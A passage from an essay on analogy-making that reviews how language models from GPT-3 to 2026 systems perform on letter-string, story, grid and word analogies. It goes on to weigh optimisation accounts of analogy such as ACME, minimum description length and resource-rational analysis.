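| Word analogies with four terms | 57 | As good or better |
| Choosing the analogous story | 54 | Worse (0.37 times as high) |

If people solve half the problems, odds 1.88 times as high mean solving about 65% of them. GPT-3 also tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem as people did, such as matrices that combined several rules. Some of the letter-string problems required applying a change in letters to another subject, such as temperature. For example, if abc changes to abd, "cold cool warm" should change to "cold cool hot". GPT-3 did well on problems like this.

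The stories, including one about a hawk and a hunter, came from Gentner and colleagues. GPT-3 had to choose between two new stories, only one of which had the same causal plot as the original. It did better than chance when the characters were also similar, but not reliably when they were different. In a first trial by Webb and colleagues, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 in both cases.

They also gave GPT-3 Duncker's radiation problem. Given the problem alone, GPT-3 suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumour. When it was first given the story of the general, it suggested aiming several weak rays to meet at the tumour, and it could match the parts of the story to the parts of the problem. When two irrelevant stories were included with the general's, it suggested the injection again, but it returned to the rays after a hint to consider the stories. Gick and Holyoak's participants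 had shown much the same pattern. But these were single demonstrations, and GPT-3's training data probably included both the problem and the story, which have been in print for decades.

GPT-3 was much less successful with the children's problem of moving balls to a distant bowl. It could match the jewels, bottles and carpet in the genie story with the objects in the problem, but most of its plans made no mechanical sense. Webb and colleagues attribute this to a poor understanding of physical objects rather than an inability to map one situation onto another. That is reasonable, though matching the objects is of little use to a solver who can't draw the right inference from the match.

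None of these tests required GPT-3 to recall an analogy from its past, the step that Gick and Holyoak's participants found hardest. GPT-3 has no memory of particular episodes, and it returned to its first answer once the general's story was no longer in the text it was processing. Petersen and colleagues suggest treating the training data as a model's memory, but these experiments didn't measure whether GPT-3 drew on a particular analogy in that data.

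The results do not depend entirely on GPT-3. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a replication with the same main title as the original, De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) ran the tests on Mixtral-8x7B, whose parameters anyone can download. They confirmed the main effects for the digit matrices.

### Fictional alphabets

Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that GPT-3 might have learned from similar problems on the internet. They shuffled the alphabet, gave the models the new order with each letter-string problem, and found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell ran similar tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place and also used two invented alphabets made of symbols. People remained accurate on the altered problems, while the GPT models'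 accuracy fell sharply.

Lewis and Mitchell checked whether the models could use a fictional alphabet at all by asking which letter came just before or after another. In one set of checks, all the answers were correct for symbols and for letters in their usual places, but only 82% were correct for letters that had moved. The familiar order apparently interfered with the new one. A problem may need several such steps, so these errors can add up. If each of four steps succeeds 82% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only 45% of the time.

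In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that the models' weakness was in counting. Their shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t, and a later stretch of it runs j r q a h v g m.

In one puzzle, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. The puzzle uses a fictional alphabet in which m comes two places after v, so the last letter should move two places, from f to t, giving k w b t. To find this answer, the solver has to work out how far apart the letters are in the list, and language models were known to be poor at counting items in a list.

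Webb and colleagues gave 99 people such problems with moves of one place, and 97 others problems with moves of two. People clearly outperformed GPT-4. But a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs, which it used to look up the letters' positions, did about as well as people. Judging by its error counts, it solved 40 of 60 problems with moves of one place and 30 of 60 with moves of two. It did nearly as well with a second, unpublished fictional alphabet, so it was not relying on remembered answers.

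Many of the errors were sensible. Suppose x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to put the letters in the order of the fictional alphabet, so h r q a j should become j r q a h. But a solver could also conclude that the second and fourth letters swap, and answer h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 (46%) followed a valid alternative rule like this, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's work.

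The comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 is flawed because Webb and colleagues told the version without programs to give only the answer, while the other version usually wrote out its reasoning first. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from writing out the reasoning. But one group of problems supports their explanation. GPT-4 failed nine of the ten problems in which it had to extend a sequence by a move of two places, and it used a program to measure the interval only in the one it solved.

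Whether the reply succeeds depends on which abilities one considers part of analogy-making. Someone who can't see the shapes in Raven's test may still reason well about relations, and Webb and colleagues think the same applies to difficulty with counting. Lewis and Mitchell object that a person who understands "successor" can apply it to almost any new order by looking along the list. GPT-4 could find the rule but often needed help to apply the relation to unfamiliar material, which is a large part of what analogies are for.

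### Newer models on stories

The systems in that exchange are now old, and Donvito and Lieto remarked in 2026 that no one had yet systematically assessed systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. Many current models routinely write out long chains of reasoning and run programs, both of which helped GPT-4. They probably fail on shuffled alphabets less often than GPT-4 did without those aids, but we can't tell from the old scores how much better they are.

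*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on stories. The researchers gave models one story and asked them to score 20 candidates. The correct candidates illustrated the same proverb as the original. In one such pair, an entrepreneur weeps when she remembers starting a business but says the hardship improved her, and a village presenter grows stronger through repeated setbacks. Some wrong candidates resembled the original on the surface.

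The main measure was mean average precision, which is high when the correct candidate stories are near the top of the ranking. If a model ranks two correct stories first and fourth, its precision is 1 out of 1 at rank one and 2 out of 4 at rank four, which average to 0.75. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82. Two small Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, scored about 0.35. When McGovern and colleagues compared correct and incorrect stories in pairs, the large models ranked the correct one higher 89% of the time, and the small models did so less than half the time.

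The best models of late 2025 could usually pick out a shared plot among distractions, which GPT-3 had failed to do reliably when the characters were different. The experiment had no human participants, though, and a model might get some answers right by associating each story with a familiar proverb instead of comparing the two stories. Hofstadter would call that an analogy too, since he treats "sour grapes" as a category, but for Gentner it would matter whether the model had matched the events in one story with those in the other.

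### Coloured grids

The best-known visual tests come from Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and makes the same change to a new grid. Each task is like a letter-string problem with several examples. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It consists of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and people can solve all of the games.

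The scores below come from the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). A harness is the software that connects a model to the test.

| Test | Model | Date | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Verified by the foundation | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at release | March 2026, revised in April | Verified by the foundation | 0.5% |
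| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Verified by the foundation | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard harness, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Harness using OpenAI's own features for managing context | 99.9% |

The first score is good evidence that current models can find an unfamiliar rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. It counts against the view that language models can only repeat remembered answers. It is weaker evidence that they can do this in a new kind of task, because developers have had years to train models on similar puzzles.

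The ARC-AGI-3 scores are weaker evidence about analogy, because a player also has to explore, plan and keep track of what has happened. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 37 percentage points when only the harness changed, so its lower score can't be a measure of analogy-making alone.

A correct grid also doesn't show which rule produced it. Suppose the intended rule is "keep the largest shape", and the largest shape in every example is blue. A solver that keeps whatever is blue will get the right answer as long as the coincidence continues. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by asking models to state their rule as well as draw the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around basic concepts such as "inside" and "outside".

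When the models received the grids as text, some were as accurate as people, but their rules captured the intended concept much less often than people's did. When they received images, their accuracy fell sharply, although many of their rules were still right and they failed only in applying them. A score based only on finished grids would overrate the models on text and underrate them on images. The models, which included OpenAI's o3, are no longer the strongest, and the rule a model states may not be the one it used. But the study is a good reason not to treat a score of 97.5% as proof that a model solves the puzzles as people do.

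### Word analogies as parallelograms

The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed a geometric theory of analogy in 1973, long before there were language models. In their theory, concepts are points in a mental space, and a relation is the step from one point to another. To complete "A is to B as C is to what?", one starts at C and takes the same step that leads from A to B. This leads to the point B − A + C, which forms a parallelogram with the other three.

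Suppose we give four words two numbers each, one for the kind of animal and one for its age.

| Word | Kind of animal | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Kitten | 2 | 1 |
| Cat | 2 | 5 |
| Puppy | 6 | 1 |
| Dog | 7 | 6 |

For "kitten is to cat as puppy is to what?", the calculation is (2, 5) − (2, 1) + (6, 1) = (6, 5). No word is at exactly that point, so we choose the one whose direction from the origin is most similar. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is above 0.99 for dog, 0.88 for cat and 0.86 for puppy, so the answer is dog. Programs that learn word vectors from text use hundreds of numbers for each word, and the individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

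This method attracted attention in 2013, when researchers found that king − man + woman came close to queen. But the nearest word is often one of the three in the question, so programs often find the expected answer only because they exclude those three. A simpler method, choosing a word close to C and ignoring the first pair, also often works. For example, dog is closely associated with puppy, whatever the relation between kitten and cat. In 2020, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths found that simple similarity predicted the full range of people's answers better than the parallelogram did.

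Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, defend the theory by arguing that people are better at recognising good analogies than at producing them. They gave six models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, the same 846 problems and collected 40 answers per problem from each. They then asked 390 people to rate how well the models' answers, and answers people had given in 2020, preserved the relation. For example, given "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what?", raters preferred the models' "shock" to the best human answer, "chaos".

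Five of the six models received higher average ratings than people, but by less than 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, mainly because people's less common answers lowered their average. People's most frequent answer made up 64% of their responses, compared with 85% for the models. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers, no model was significantly better overall than people. The models were consistent partly because of a setting that prevented them from choosing very unlikely words.

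The evidence for the parallelogram comes from the ratings. Raters tended to prefer the models' answers where those fitted the parallelogram better than people's did, whereas closeness to C didn't help. Liu and colleagues then adjusted the word vectors to form better parallelograms. After that, the method's first choice matched the word a person had given 9.8% of the time, up from 4.8%. The correlation with people's ratings also rose, but only from 0.16 to 0.24. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings, so most of what makes one answer seem better than another is something other than its fit to the parallelogram.

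The parallelograms were in GloVe, a separate set of word vectors, not in the language models. Liu and colleagues examined the internal vectors of four of the models and found that these vectors predicted the ratings much less well. In Marr's terms, the parallelogram may partly describe what a good answer is, but it seems to be a poor description of how the models find one.

### Tracing an analogy through a network

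Current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a series of layers. In each layer every token has a vector, and a mechanism called attention lets a token draw information from earlier ones. Attention compares vectors for similarity, and Webb and colleagues think this may help explain how such a network could learn to map one situation onto another. Because attention uses one set of vectors to find another, they also see a likeness to binding a role to its filler, which LISA does by timing.

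Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, looked for signs of mapping in three older open models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. One of their problems was "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to what?" They removed problems that a model could solve without the first pair, for example by completing "*1984* is to" with George Orwell. They also removed problems in which the model couldn't identify who wrote the books. For each model, they took 500 of the remaining problems that it answered correctly and 500 that it got wrong.

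They then did three things to the networks:

1. They blocked the flow of information from one part of the sentence to the point where the answer begins. Blocking "*Persuasion*" made little difference. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "*1984*" in the middle and upper layers did much more damage, so the model was probably using information gathered at those two places.
2. They copied the internal vector for a name such as "Jane Austen" into a different sentence, which led the model to describe in words what the vector contained. In both right and wrong cases it held facts about the person. The relation "author of" turned up much more often in the right cases.
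3. They tried to repair wrong answers. Replacing the first pair with one from a problem that the model had solved corrected between 32% and 38% of them, depending on the model. For those still wrong, they copied the vector for the second name into the position of the word "as", which corrected another 26% to 38%.

The last result suggests that a model can extract the relation and still fail to apply it to the second pair. Lee and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually apply the relation easily once they have found it. Their figures for the repairs by copying are probably somewhat high, because they report the combination of layers that worked best. Even so, changing the network and seeing the answer change is stronger evidence than finding a pattern in the network, which might play no part in producing the answer.

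They also compared pairs of stories. For each token in one story, they found the token in the other with the most similar internal vector, and counted the pairs in which each token was the other's best match. The score is the share of the shorter story's tokens that belong to such pairs. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When a model correctly chose the analogous story, that story scored higher against the original than a distractor with similar wording did. When it chose wrongly, the distractor scored higher in most layers.

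This resembles one-to-one correspondence in structure-mapping theory, and it is the closest any of these studies comes to finding a mapping inside a language model. But the score counts matching tokens without checking whether they fill matching roles, which parallel connectivity requires. Lee and colleagues also didn't test whether altering the matches would change the model's choice, although they had run that kind of test on the word analogies.

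A probe is a small program trained to read some fact from a network's internal vectors. McGovern and colleagues used probes to look for rhetorical parallels in Latin sermons, such as "health might be wounded, life might die". The probes scored about 0.93 on the small Llama models' vectors, while the models scored less than 0.2 when asked directly. But parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and a method that looked only at distance scored 0.98, so the probes may have detected little more than closeness. The gap between probing and asking therefore may not show that the models contain knowledge they fail to use. On the stories, where distance couldn't help, probing the small models worked no better than asking them.

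Gentner and Forbus had left open whether a network could process analogies without a symbolic component. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* that training can produce such a component without anyone building it in. If they are right, the choice between neural networks and symbols that divided LISA's designers from SME's may be less sharp than it seemed.

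Linguists also use "analogy" to mean forming a new word on the pattern of similar known words instead of by a general rule. In *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) find that language models use mechanisms of this kind when they extend word formation to new cases. This fits Hofstadter's broad use of the term, which covers any matching of something new to something remembered. It doesn't show that a model maps relations in Gentner's sense, because two words can be alike only in their letters and sounds.

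### Hofstadter and Mitchell on current systems

Hofstadter's view of such networks has changed. In a 2023 interview quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come from a network in which signals travel in only one direction. A participant in the discussion replied that signals don't travel in only one direction overall, because the model adds each token it produces to the text and then processes the longer text. This is a kind of loop, but it is very different from Hofstadter's central cognitive loop, in which an old memory comes to mind and the person looks at it afresh.

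In May 2026 Hofstadter published "Is there an 'I' in AI?" in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. The Substack writer kwnorton quotes it at length in *Strange Recursive Loops Versus Natural Recursive Spirals*. Hofstadter argues that when words behave like the things they stand for, they refer to those things and have meaning, and that there is then thinking behind them. He sums this up as "Meaning is as meaning does." He believes that the words of today's models have meaning by this test, "albeit only to a limited degree, so far".

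His evidence comes from puzzles about everyday objects. One model had to stack nine eggs, a laptop, a nail and two other objects. It gave a sensible arrangement, and he was impressed that it seemed to fit how the world works. But the model's answer also claimed that the sharp tip of the upright nail would stop the nail from rolling off, which makes no sense. When Mitchell gave another model a similar puzzle, its answer rested a full glass of water on a marshmallow. Such mistakes revive Hofstadter's doubt that language models have concepts at all, and he admits that the doubt is "a huge relief to me".

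Hofstadter thinks a concept is a bundle of analogies, so asking whether a model has concepts also means asking whether it makes analogies. He now seems to accept that current models make analogies to some extent. He doesn't think they have much of a self yet, but he fears that a machine may soon have a real "I", perhaps by 2033. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reproduces a letter in which Hofstadter firmly disagrees with a correspondent who believed that conversations with language models had confirmed his theory of consciousness.

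Mitchell is more interested in how the models get their answers than in whether they have a self. In her work on shuffled alphabets and coloured grids, she investigates how a model reached its answer even when the answer is correct, which seems the better method. A model's mistake about a marshmallow under a glass of water is memorable, but it doesn't show how often models fail, and people fail at simple puzzles too. The alphabet and grid tests show when accuracy falls and which rules the models state, and other researchers can repeat them on each new system.

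Hofstadter also notes that current systems have no lifetime of experience and no memory of particular episodes. For his theory, this gap is more serious than bad advice about stacking eggs. A language model can compare the long wait on the pier with the hopeless anagram if someone describes both, but Hofstadter remembered the pier while working on the anagram, without anyone mentioning it.

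## Is analogy-making itself a kind of optimisation?

A person who has to throw an unfamiliar object can start with the motion that works for similar objects, then adjust their hand speed and the object's tilt until the throws go well. *The Evolving Mind* (1993) gives this example, and describes analogy as "the mind's main tool for optimizing goal functions in complex environments". The two accounts are compatible in this example, because the goal determines what counts as a good throw, an analogy supplies the first attempt, and trial and error improves it.

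A bolder claim is that making the analogy is also optimisation. On this view, someone who matches the atom to the solar system is finding the mapping that scores best on some measure, and a theorist should be able to write that measure down. One such measure is how well the parts of a mapping support one another, and another is how little information it takes to state the whole analogy.

### How ACME settles on a mapping

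Holyoak and Thagard's ACME, the Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine, has one unit for each possible correspondence between two situations. The units excite or inhibit one another until only some are active, and those form the program's mapping.

Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, tested ACME's predictions on the comparison between the 1991 Gulf crisis and the Second World War. If Saddam Hussein is Hitler, President Bush could be Roosevelt or Churchill, and the United States of 1991 could be the wartime United States or wartime Britain. That gives four units. ACME links them according to three kinds of constraint, to which we can give some simple weights:

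- **Structure.** Bush–Roosevelt and US–US support each other, because each man led the country in question, so a link of +1 joins them. Another joins Bush–Churchill and US–Britain. Rival partners for the same person or country inhibit each other, with a link of −2.
- **Meaning.** A special unit that is always fully active supports matches between similar things. ACME applies this to the terms that describe people and countries, but to keep the example small we can give US–US a direct link of +0.3.
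- **Purpose.** A second special unit supports matches that matter to the thinker's goal. At first it has no links here.

The quantity that the network tends to increase is

G = Σ wᵢⱼ × aᵢ × aⱼ, summed over every linked pair of units,

where w is the weight of the link and a is the activity of each unit, from 0 to 1 in this example.

| Fully active units | Structure | Meaning | G |
|---|---|---|---|
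| Bush–Roosevelt, US–US | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Bush–Churchill, US–Britain | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bush–Churchill, US–US | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bush–Roosevelt, US–Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | −2 | 0.3 | −1.7 |

Suppose every unit starts with an activity of 0.1. US–US receives 0.1 from its partner, −0.2 from its rival and 0.3 from the meaning unit, for a total of 0.2, and becomes more active. The other three each receive 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 and weaken. As US–US grows, it strengthens Bush–Roosevelt again and suppresses US–Britain, which leaves Bush–Churchill with no support. The network settles on the Roosevelt mapping. If the thinker is mainly interested in which country opposed Hitler first, a purpose link of 0.5 to US–Britain raises the Churchill mapping's score to 1.5, and the network settles on that mapping instead. Burns and Holyoak adjusted the score in much the same way when they set ACME to favour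 matching the start of one letter string with the end of another.

ACME searches locally, like the methods engineers use to train neural networks, so it doesn't always find the highest score. If the Churchill mapping is already fully active and there is no purpose link, changing any one unit lowers G, so the network can stay at a score of 1 even though 1.3 is possible.

It is less clear that ACME searches at run time. No unit calculates G or compares complete mappings. Each responds only to its neighbours, much as the currents in a circuit minimise power without any component adding up the total. The structure-mapping engine can also arrive at high-scoring mappings, but it fits the description of a search better because it scores whole mappings and ranks them.

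In a survey and an experiment, Spellman and Holyoak found that people strongly tended to give coherent answers, in which someone who matches Bush with Churchill, for example, also matches the United States with Britain. This is good evidence that people satisfy several constraints together instead of choosing each match separately, but it doesn't show that they do so with a network of competing units. At least one later program meets Holyoak and Thagard's three constraints through guided retrieval from memory, without any units for correspondences.

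### The shortest description

ACME scores mappings between descriptions that somebody has already written. A second approach also scores the descriptions, using the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed for choosing between scientific theories. Under this principle, the best theory minimises the number of bits needed to state the theory plus the number needed to state the data with the theory's help. An efficient code uses −log₂ P bits for an item with probability P, so an item expected one time in eight takes 3 bits and an item expected half the time takes 1.

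Cornuejols (1996), in *Analogy as Minimization of Description Length*, applied this to Copycat's puzzles. If abc changes to abd, what does iijjkk change to? The cost of the answer iijjll has four parts:

| What one has to state | Bits |
|---|---|
| abc is a run of three successive letters, read to the right | 8.00 |
| The rule is "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" | 1.58 |
| In the target, pairs of letters take the place of letters | 4.70 |
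| The target starts at I instead of A | 5.70 |
| Total | 19.98 |

The literal answer iijjkl took 23.3 bits to describe. The method favours shared structure because the pattern and the rule apply to both strings and so need stating only once.

The original puzzle, with ijk, shows how much depends on the code. "Replace the last letter by its successor" gives ijl, and "replace the last letter by d" gives ijd. Both rules turn abc into abd, and both analogies need the same description of abc and ijk, so only the end of the rule matters. A simple code could first state whether a relation or a particular letter comes next, then pick one of four relations, which takes 2 bits, or one of 26 letters, which takes log₂ 26 = 4.70 bits. We can compare two versions of this code, one that gives relations a probability of 1/2 and one that gives them a probability of 1/16.

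| | Relation expected 1 time in 2 | Relation expected 1 time in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| "its successor" | 1 + 2 = 3 bits | 4 + 2 = 6 bits |
| "d" | 1 + 4.70 = 5.70 bits | 0.09 + 4.70 = 4.79 bits |
| Winner | ijl, by 2.70 bits | ijd, by 1.21 bits |

The answer changes although the puzzle, the rules and the principle stay the same. With this code, ijl is the preferred answer only if the solver expects a relation in more than about 13% of cases.

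Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence had the same problem. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* points out that the choice between general-purpose computer languages stops mattering once the data are long enough. But a letter-string puzzle has only about a dozen letters, and the description lengths of its answers often differ by only a few bits, so the choice of language can easily determine which answer ranks first.

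### Do people prefer the shortest analogy?

Cornuejols tried the method on xcg, which has no pattern of its own. The rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" took 22.1 bits and "replace the rightmost letter by D" took 24.8. Of 49 people, who could give more than one answer, 43 suggested xch and 4 suggested xcd, so the answer needing fewer bits was more popular, as the method predicts. The published table shows the opposite for iijjkk, where only one person in 26 gave iijjll, the answer needing the fewest bits, and all 26 gave the literal iijjkl. Copycat gave iijjll 81% of the time, so the human figures may be a misprint, but Cornuejols in any case called the comparison inconclusive.

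In *A complexity based approach for solving Hofstadter's analogies* (2017), Murena, Dessalles and Cornuéjols wrote a small programming language for such puzzles and compared the lengths of its programs with the answers of 68 people. The more popular of the two leading answers had the shorter program in all but two puzzles, one of which was a familiar one.

| Puzzle | Answer | People who gave it | Bits |
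|---|---|---|---|
| ijk | ijl | 93% | 37 |
| ijk | ijd | 2.9% | 38 |
| xyz | xya | 85% | 40 |
| xyz | xyd | 4.4% | 34 |

On ijk the method correctly predicts the most common answer but underestimates its lead. If bits correspond to probabilities, a difference of one bit should make ijl twice as common as ijd, but it was 32 times as common. On xyz the method picks the wrong answer. Murena and colleagues explain that returning to the start of the alphabet takes many bits to describe in their language but is natural for people. They could give it a shorter code, but they would then be fitting the code to the answers. They admit that the order in which their code lists its concepts, which determines how many bits each one takes, is arbitrary, and suggest basing it on experiments in future.

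In *Solving Hofstadter's Analogies using Structural Information Theory*, Rijsdijk and Sileno use a different code, taken from a theory of how people organise what they perceive. *Solving analogies on words based on minimal complexity transformation* extends the general approach to word endings, as when a learner of Latin forms *vitam* from *vita* on the model of *rosa* and *rosam*. These are reasonable ways to look for a less arbitrary code, but each new code tried also makes it more likely that one will fit by chance.

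Experience could provide a better way to set the code lengths. Cornuejols suggests that practice teaches people which concepts are common, and so shortens the descriptions that use them. In the simple code above, the length for each relation could depend on how often it had appeared in a person's earlier puzzles. But the lengths would then depend on which earlier puzzles were counted. A person who takes the string for a secret message might expect particular letters, while one who takes it for a counting exercise would expect successors. Choosing the relevant experience already involves seeing the new puzzle as like some old ones, which is what Hofstadter means by analogy. That choice has to be made before the optimisation can begin, though another optimisation might make it.

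The principle also doesn't produce the descriptions it compares. Cornuejols translated the puzzles by hand, and Murena and colleagues leave open how to construct descriptions automatically. Few of their participants noticed that aababc can be read as a, ab, abc, which leads to the answer aababcd, but people found that structure more relevant once somebody pointed it out. Brevity may therefore explain why an analogy seems good without explaining how anyone thinks of it.

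### Shortcuts as the best use of limited thought

If people can't examine every description, perhaps they make the best use of their limited capacity to think. Lieder and Griffiths (2020) build a method on this idea in *Resource-rational analysis*. Infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any observed behaviour, so Lieder and Griffiths narrow the choice by assuming that people use mechanisms close to the best available to a mind with limited time and memory. The theorist specifies the problem, the available mental operations and the resources each one uses, works out which strategy best balances performance against resource use, and compares it with what people do.

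Bounded optimality is a standard from research on artificial intelligence. A program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Unlike perfect rationality, this standard is always attainable, since some program must be the best of those the machine can run.

Suppose a cook has to decide how long to roast an unfamiliar bird. She could recall one similar bird, recall three and compare them, or calculate how heat will spread through the meat. The calculation takes as much effort as recalling twelve birds.

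| Strategy | Expected value of the meal | Value minus effort, at 5 per bird recalled | Value minus effort, at 3 per bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one bird | 80 | 75 | 77 |
| Recall three birds | 88 | 73 | 79 |
| Calculate | 95 | 35 | 59 |

When recall takes a lot of effort, relying on a single analogy is the best strategy, even though it produces the worst meal on average. The cook doesn't have to work this out, because evolution or long experience may have given her the habit. This avoids the regress Simon saw in deciding how long to spend deciding. It also makes the compatibility claim more precise, since an earlier process of optimisation could have favoured a mind that thinks by analogy.

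The method might explain why people search memory by surface similarity. Comparing the relations in every memory would take far longer, so even a good policy could miss the general's story. But to show that this policy is the best one, researchers would need to measure how much time it saves and how often it fails in ordinary life.

Without such measurements, the theorist can adjust the costs until the cook's behaviour comes out as optimal. If she recalls one bird, the theorist can set the cost at 5, and if she recalls three, at 3.

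Bowers and Davis made this objection to a related family of models, Bayesian models, in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012). These models treat people as combining a prior (what they believed beforehand) with a likelihood (how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true), and many also include a utility function. They argue that modellers can change all three arbitrarily to fit their data, which makes the models unfalsifiable and able to explain "almost any behavior as optimal".

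For example, suppose people see a coin land heads 8 times in 10 and estimate its chance of heads at 60%. A modeller who assumes they started with no particular expectation predicts (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 75%. But if the modeller assumes they started as though they had already seen 10 heads and 10 tails, the prediction is 18 / 30 = 60%, and their estimate becomes perfectly rational. The model can still fail if the modeller keeps that prior for the next experiment. After 80 heads in 100 tosses, it predicts 90 / 120 = 75%, so it is wrong if people again say 60%.

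Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed why researchers build these models and how they use them, and hadn't tested the approach against specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis (2012) answered that it is sometimes unclear whether the models explain anything beyond the fact that people perform nearly optimally. The coin example suggests that both sides have a point, because a prior tells us something about people if it carries over from one experiment to the next, but not if researchers choose a new one each time.

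Another of the objections is that theories of the mind should take account of biology and processing limits as well as the problem people face. Lieder and Griffiths answer it by including such limits in the model. But this also gives the modeller more parameters to adjust, which makes independent measurement more important.

### An objective that fits anything

The difficulty is greatest when the objective can be any function. A bottle cap then counts as an optimiser, because a function can assign 1 to whatever the cap did and 0 to everything else. The same method works equally well for a person who answers wyz and for one who answers xyd. It also works for a whole pattern of behaviour, by assigning 1 to whatever the system would do in each situation.

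The construction even works for the choices that Kahneman and Tversky used to challenge expected utility theory. No utility function fits those choices if 3,000 pounds has the same utility whether guaranteed or won by chance. If "3,000 for certain" and "3,000 by luck" count as different outcomes, each can have its own utility and the contradiction disappears. People may value certainty for its own sake, but a theorist who says so has to use the same value to predict other choices, or the theory no longer rules anything out.

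Description length can measure what such a theory adds. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions could give any of 1,024 sets of answers, so recording the actual set takes 10 bits. An objective written afterwards to reward exactly those answers also takes 10 bits, so it saves nothing. Choosing one of eight objectives before the questions takes 3 bits. If the chosen objective predicts all ten answers, it saves 7 bits.

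As-if optimisation is therefore informative about a mind only if the theorist fixes the objective before seeing the behaviour it is meant to explain. By this standard, the failure of Murena and colleagues' code on xyz counts in its favour in one respect, because it shows that the code's predictions could be wrong. Hofstadter's thesis needs the same restriction, because an adult has so many memories that at least one will resemble almost any new thought, and a theorist who looks for the analogy afterwards is nearly certain to find one.

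### Where the two accounts still disagree

At Marr's computational level, the disagreement is over what a good analogy maximises and whether any fixed measure could capture it. Coherence, brevity and usefulness are different objectives, and ACME has purpose links because the most coherent mapping may not serve the thinker's goal. Copycat changes its standard for judging a structure as its view of the puzzle changes. A defender of optimisation can look for a larger measure that includes those changes, but has to write it down before seeing the answers. Griffiths himself says in Next Big Idea Club's *What AI Can Teach You About Your Brain*, a 2026 summary of his book *The Laws of Thought*, that no single piece of mathematics describes the mind, and that logic, probability theory and neural networks each describe part of it.

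The sharpest conflict is at the algorithmic level. People might compare candidate mappings against a score, weigh them all at once in a network that settles on one, as ACME does, or act on the first memory that comes to mind. All three methods could give the same answer to an easy puzzle. Donvito and Lieto therefore judge models by whether their errors and solution times correspond to people's, as well as by accuracy. For instance, a solver who checks candidates one at a time should slow down as plausible candidates multiply, while a network like ACME might not.

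There is less to argue about at the hardware level, because either neurons or silicon chips could carry out ACME's calculations. Evidence about the brain is relevant mainly to theories such as LISA that tie the algorithm to when neurons fire.

An experiment that varies the size of a prize could help decide between the views. Suppose people read a new story without its ending and see two older stories, one with similar characters and one with the same plot. They win the prize if they correctly predict how the new story ends. Earlier trials have shown that going by the characters succeeds 70% of the time with almost no effort. Comparing the plots succeeds 90% of the time, but takes effort that people would pay 10 pence to avoid. The extra 20 percentage points are worth that effort only if the prize is more than 50 pence. Resource-rational analysis predicts that people will switch strategies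 at about that point. If they still go by the characters when the prize is £5, although they compare plots well when asked to, the prediction fails. Nobody can then explain the failure by assuming that comparing plots takes more effort, because the experimenters have already measured it.

The test is harder for the optimisation account to pass if people read the older stories a week earlier and must recall one unaided. If larger prizes make them recall the story with the same plot more often, by roughly the amount the measured costs predict, the objective affects even what comes to mind. If the prize changes only how people choose between stories they have already recalled, optimisation would describe the choice, but resemblance would still determine which stories they had to choose from.
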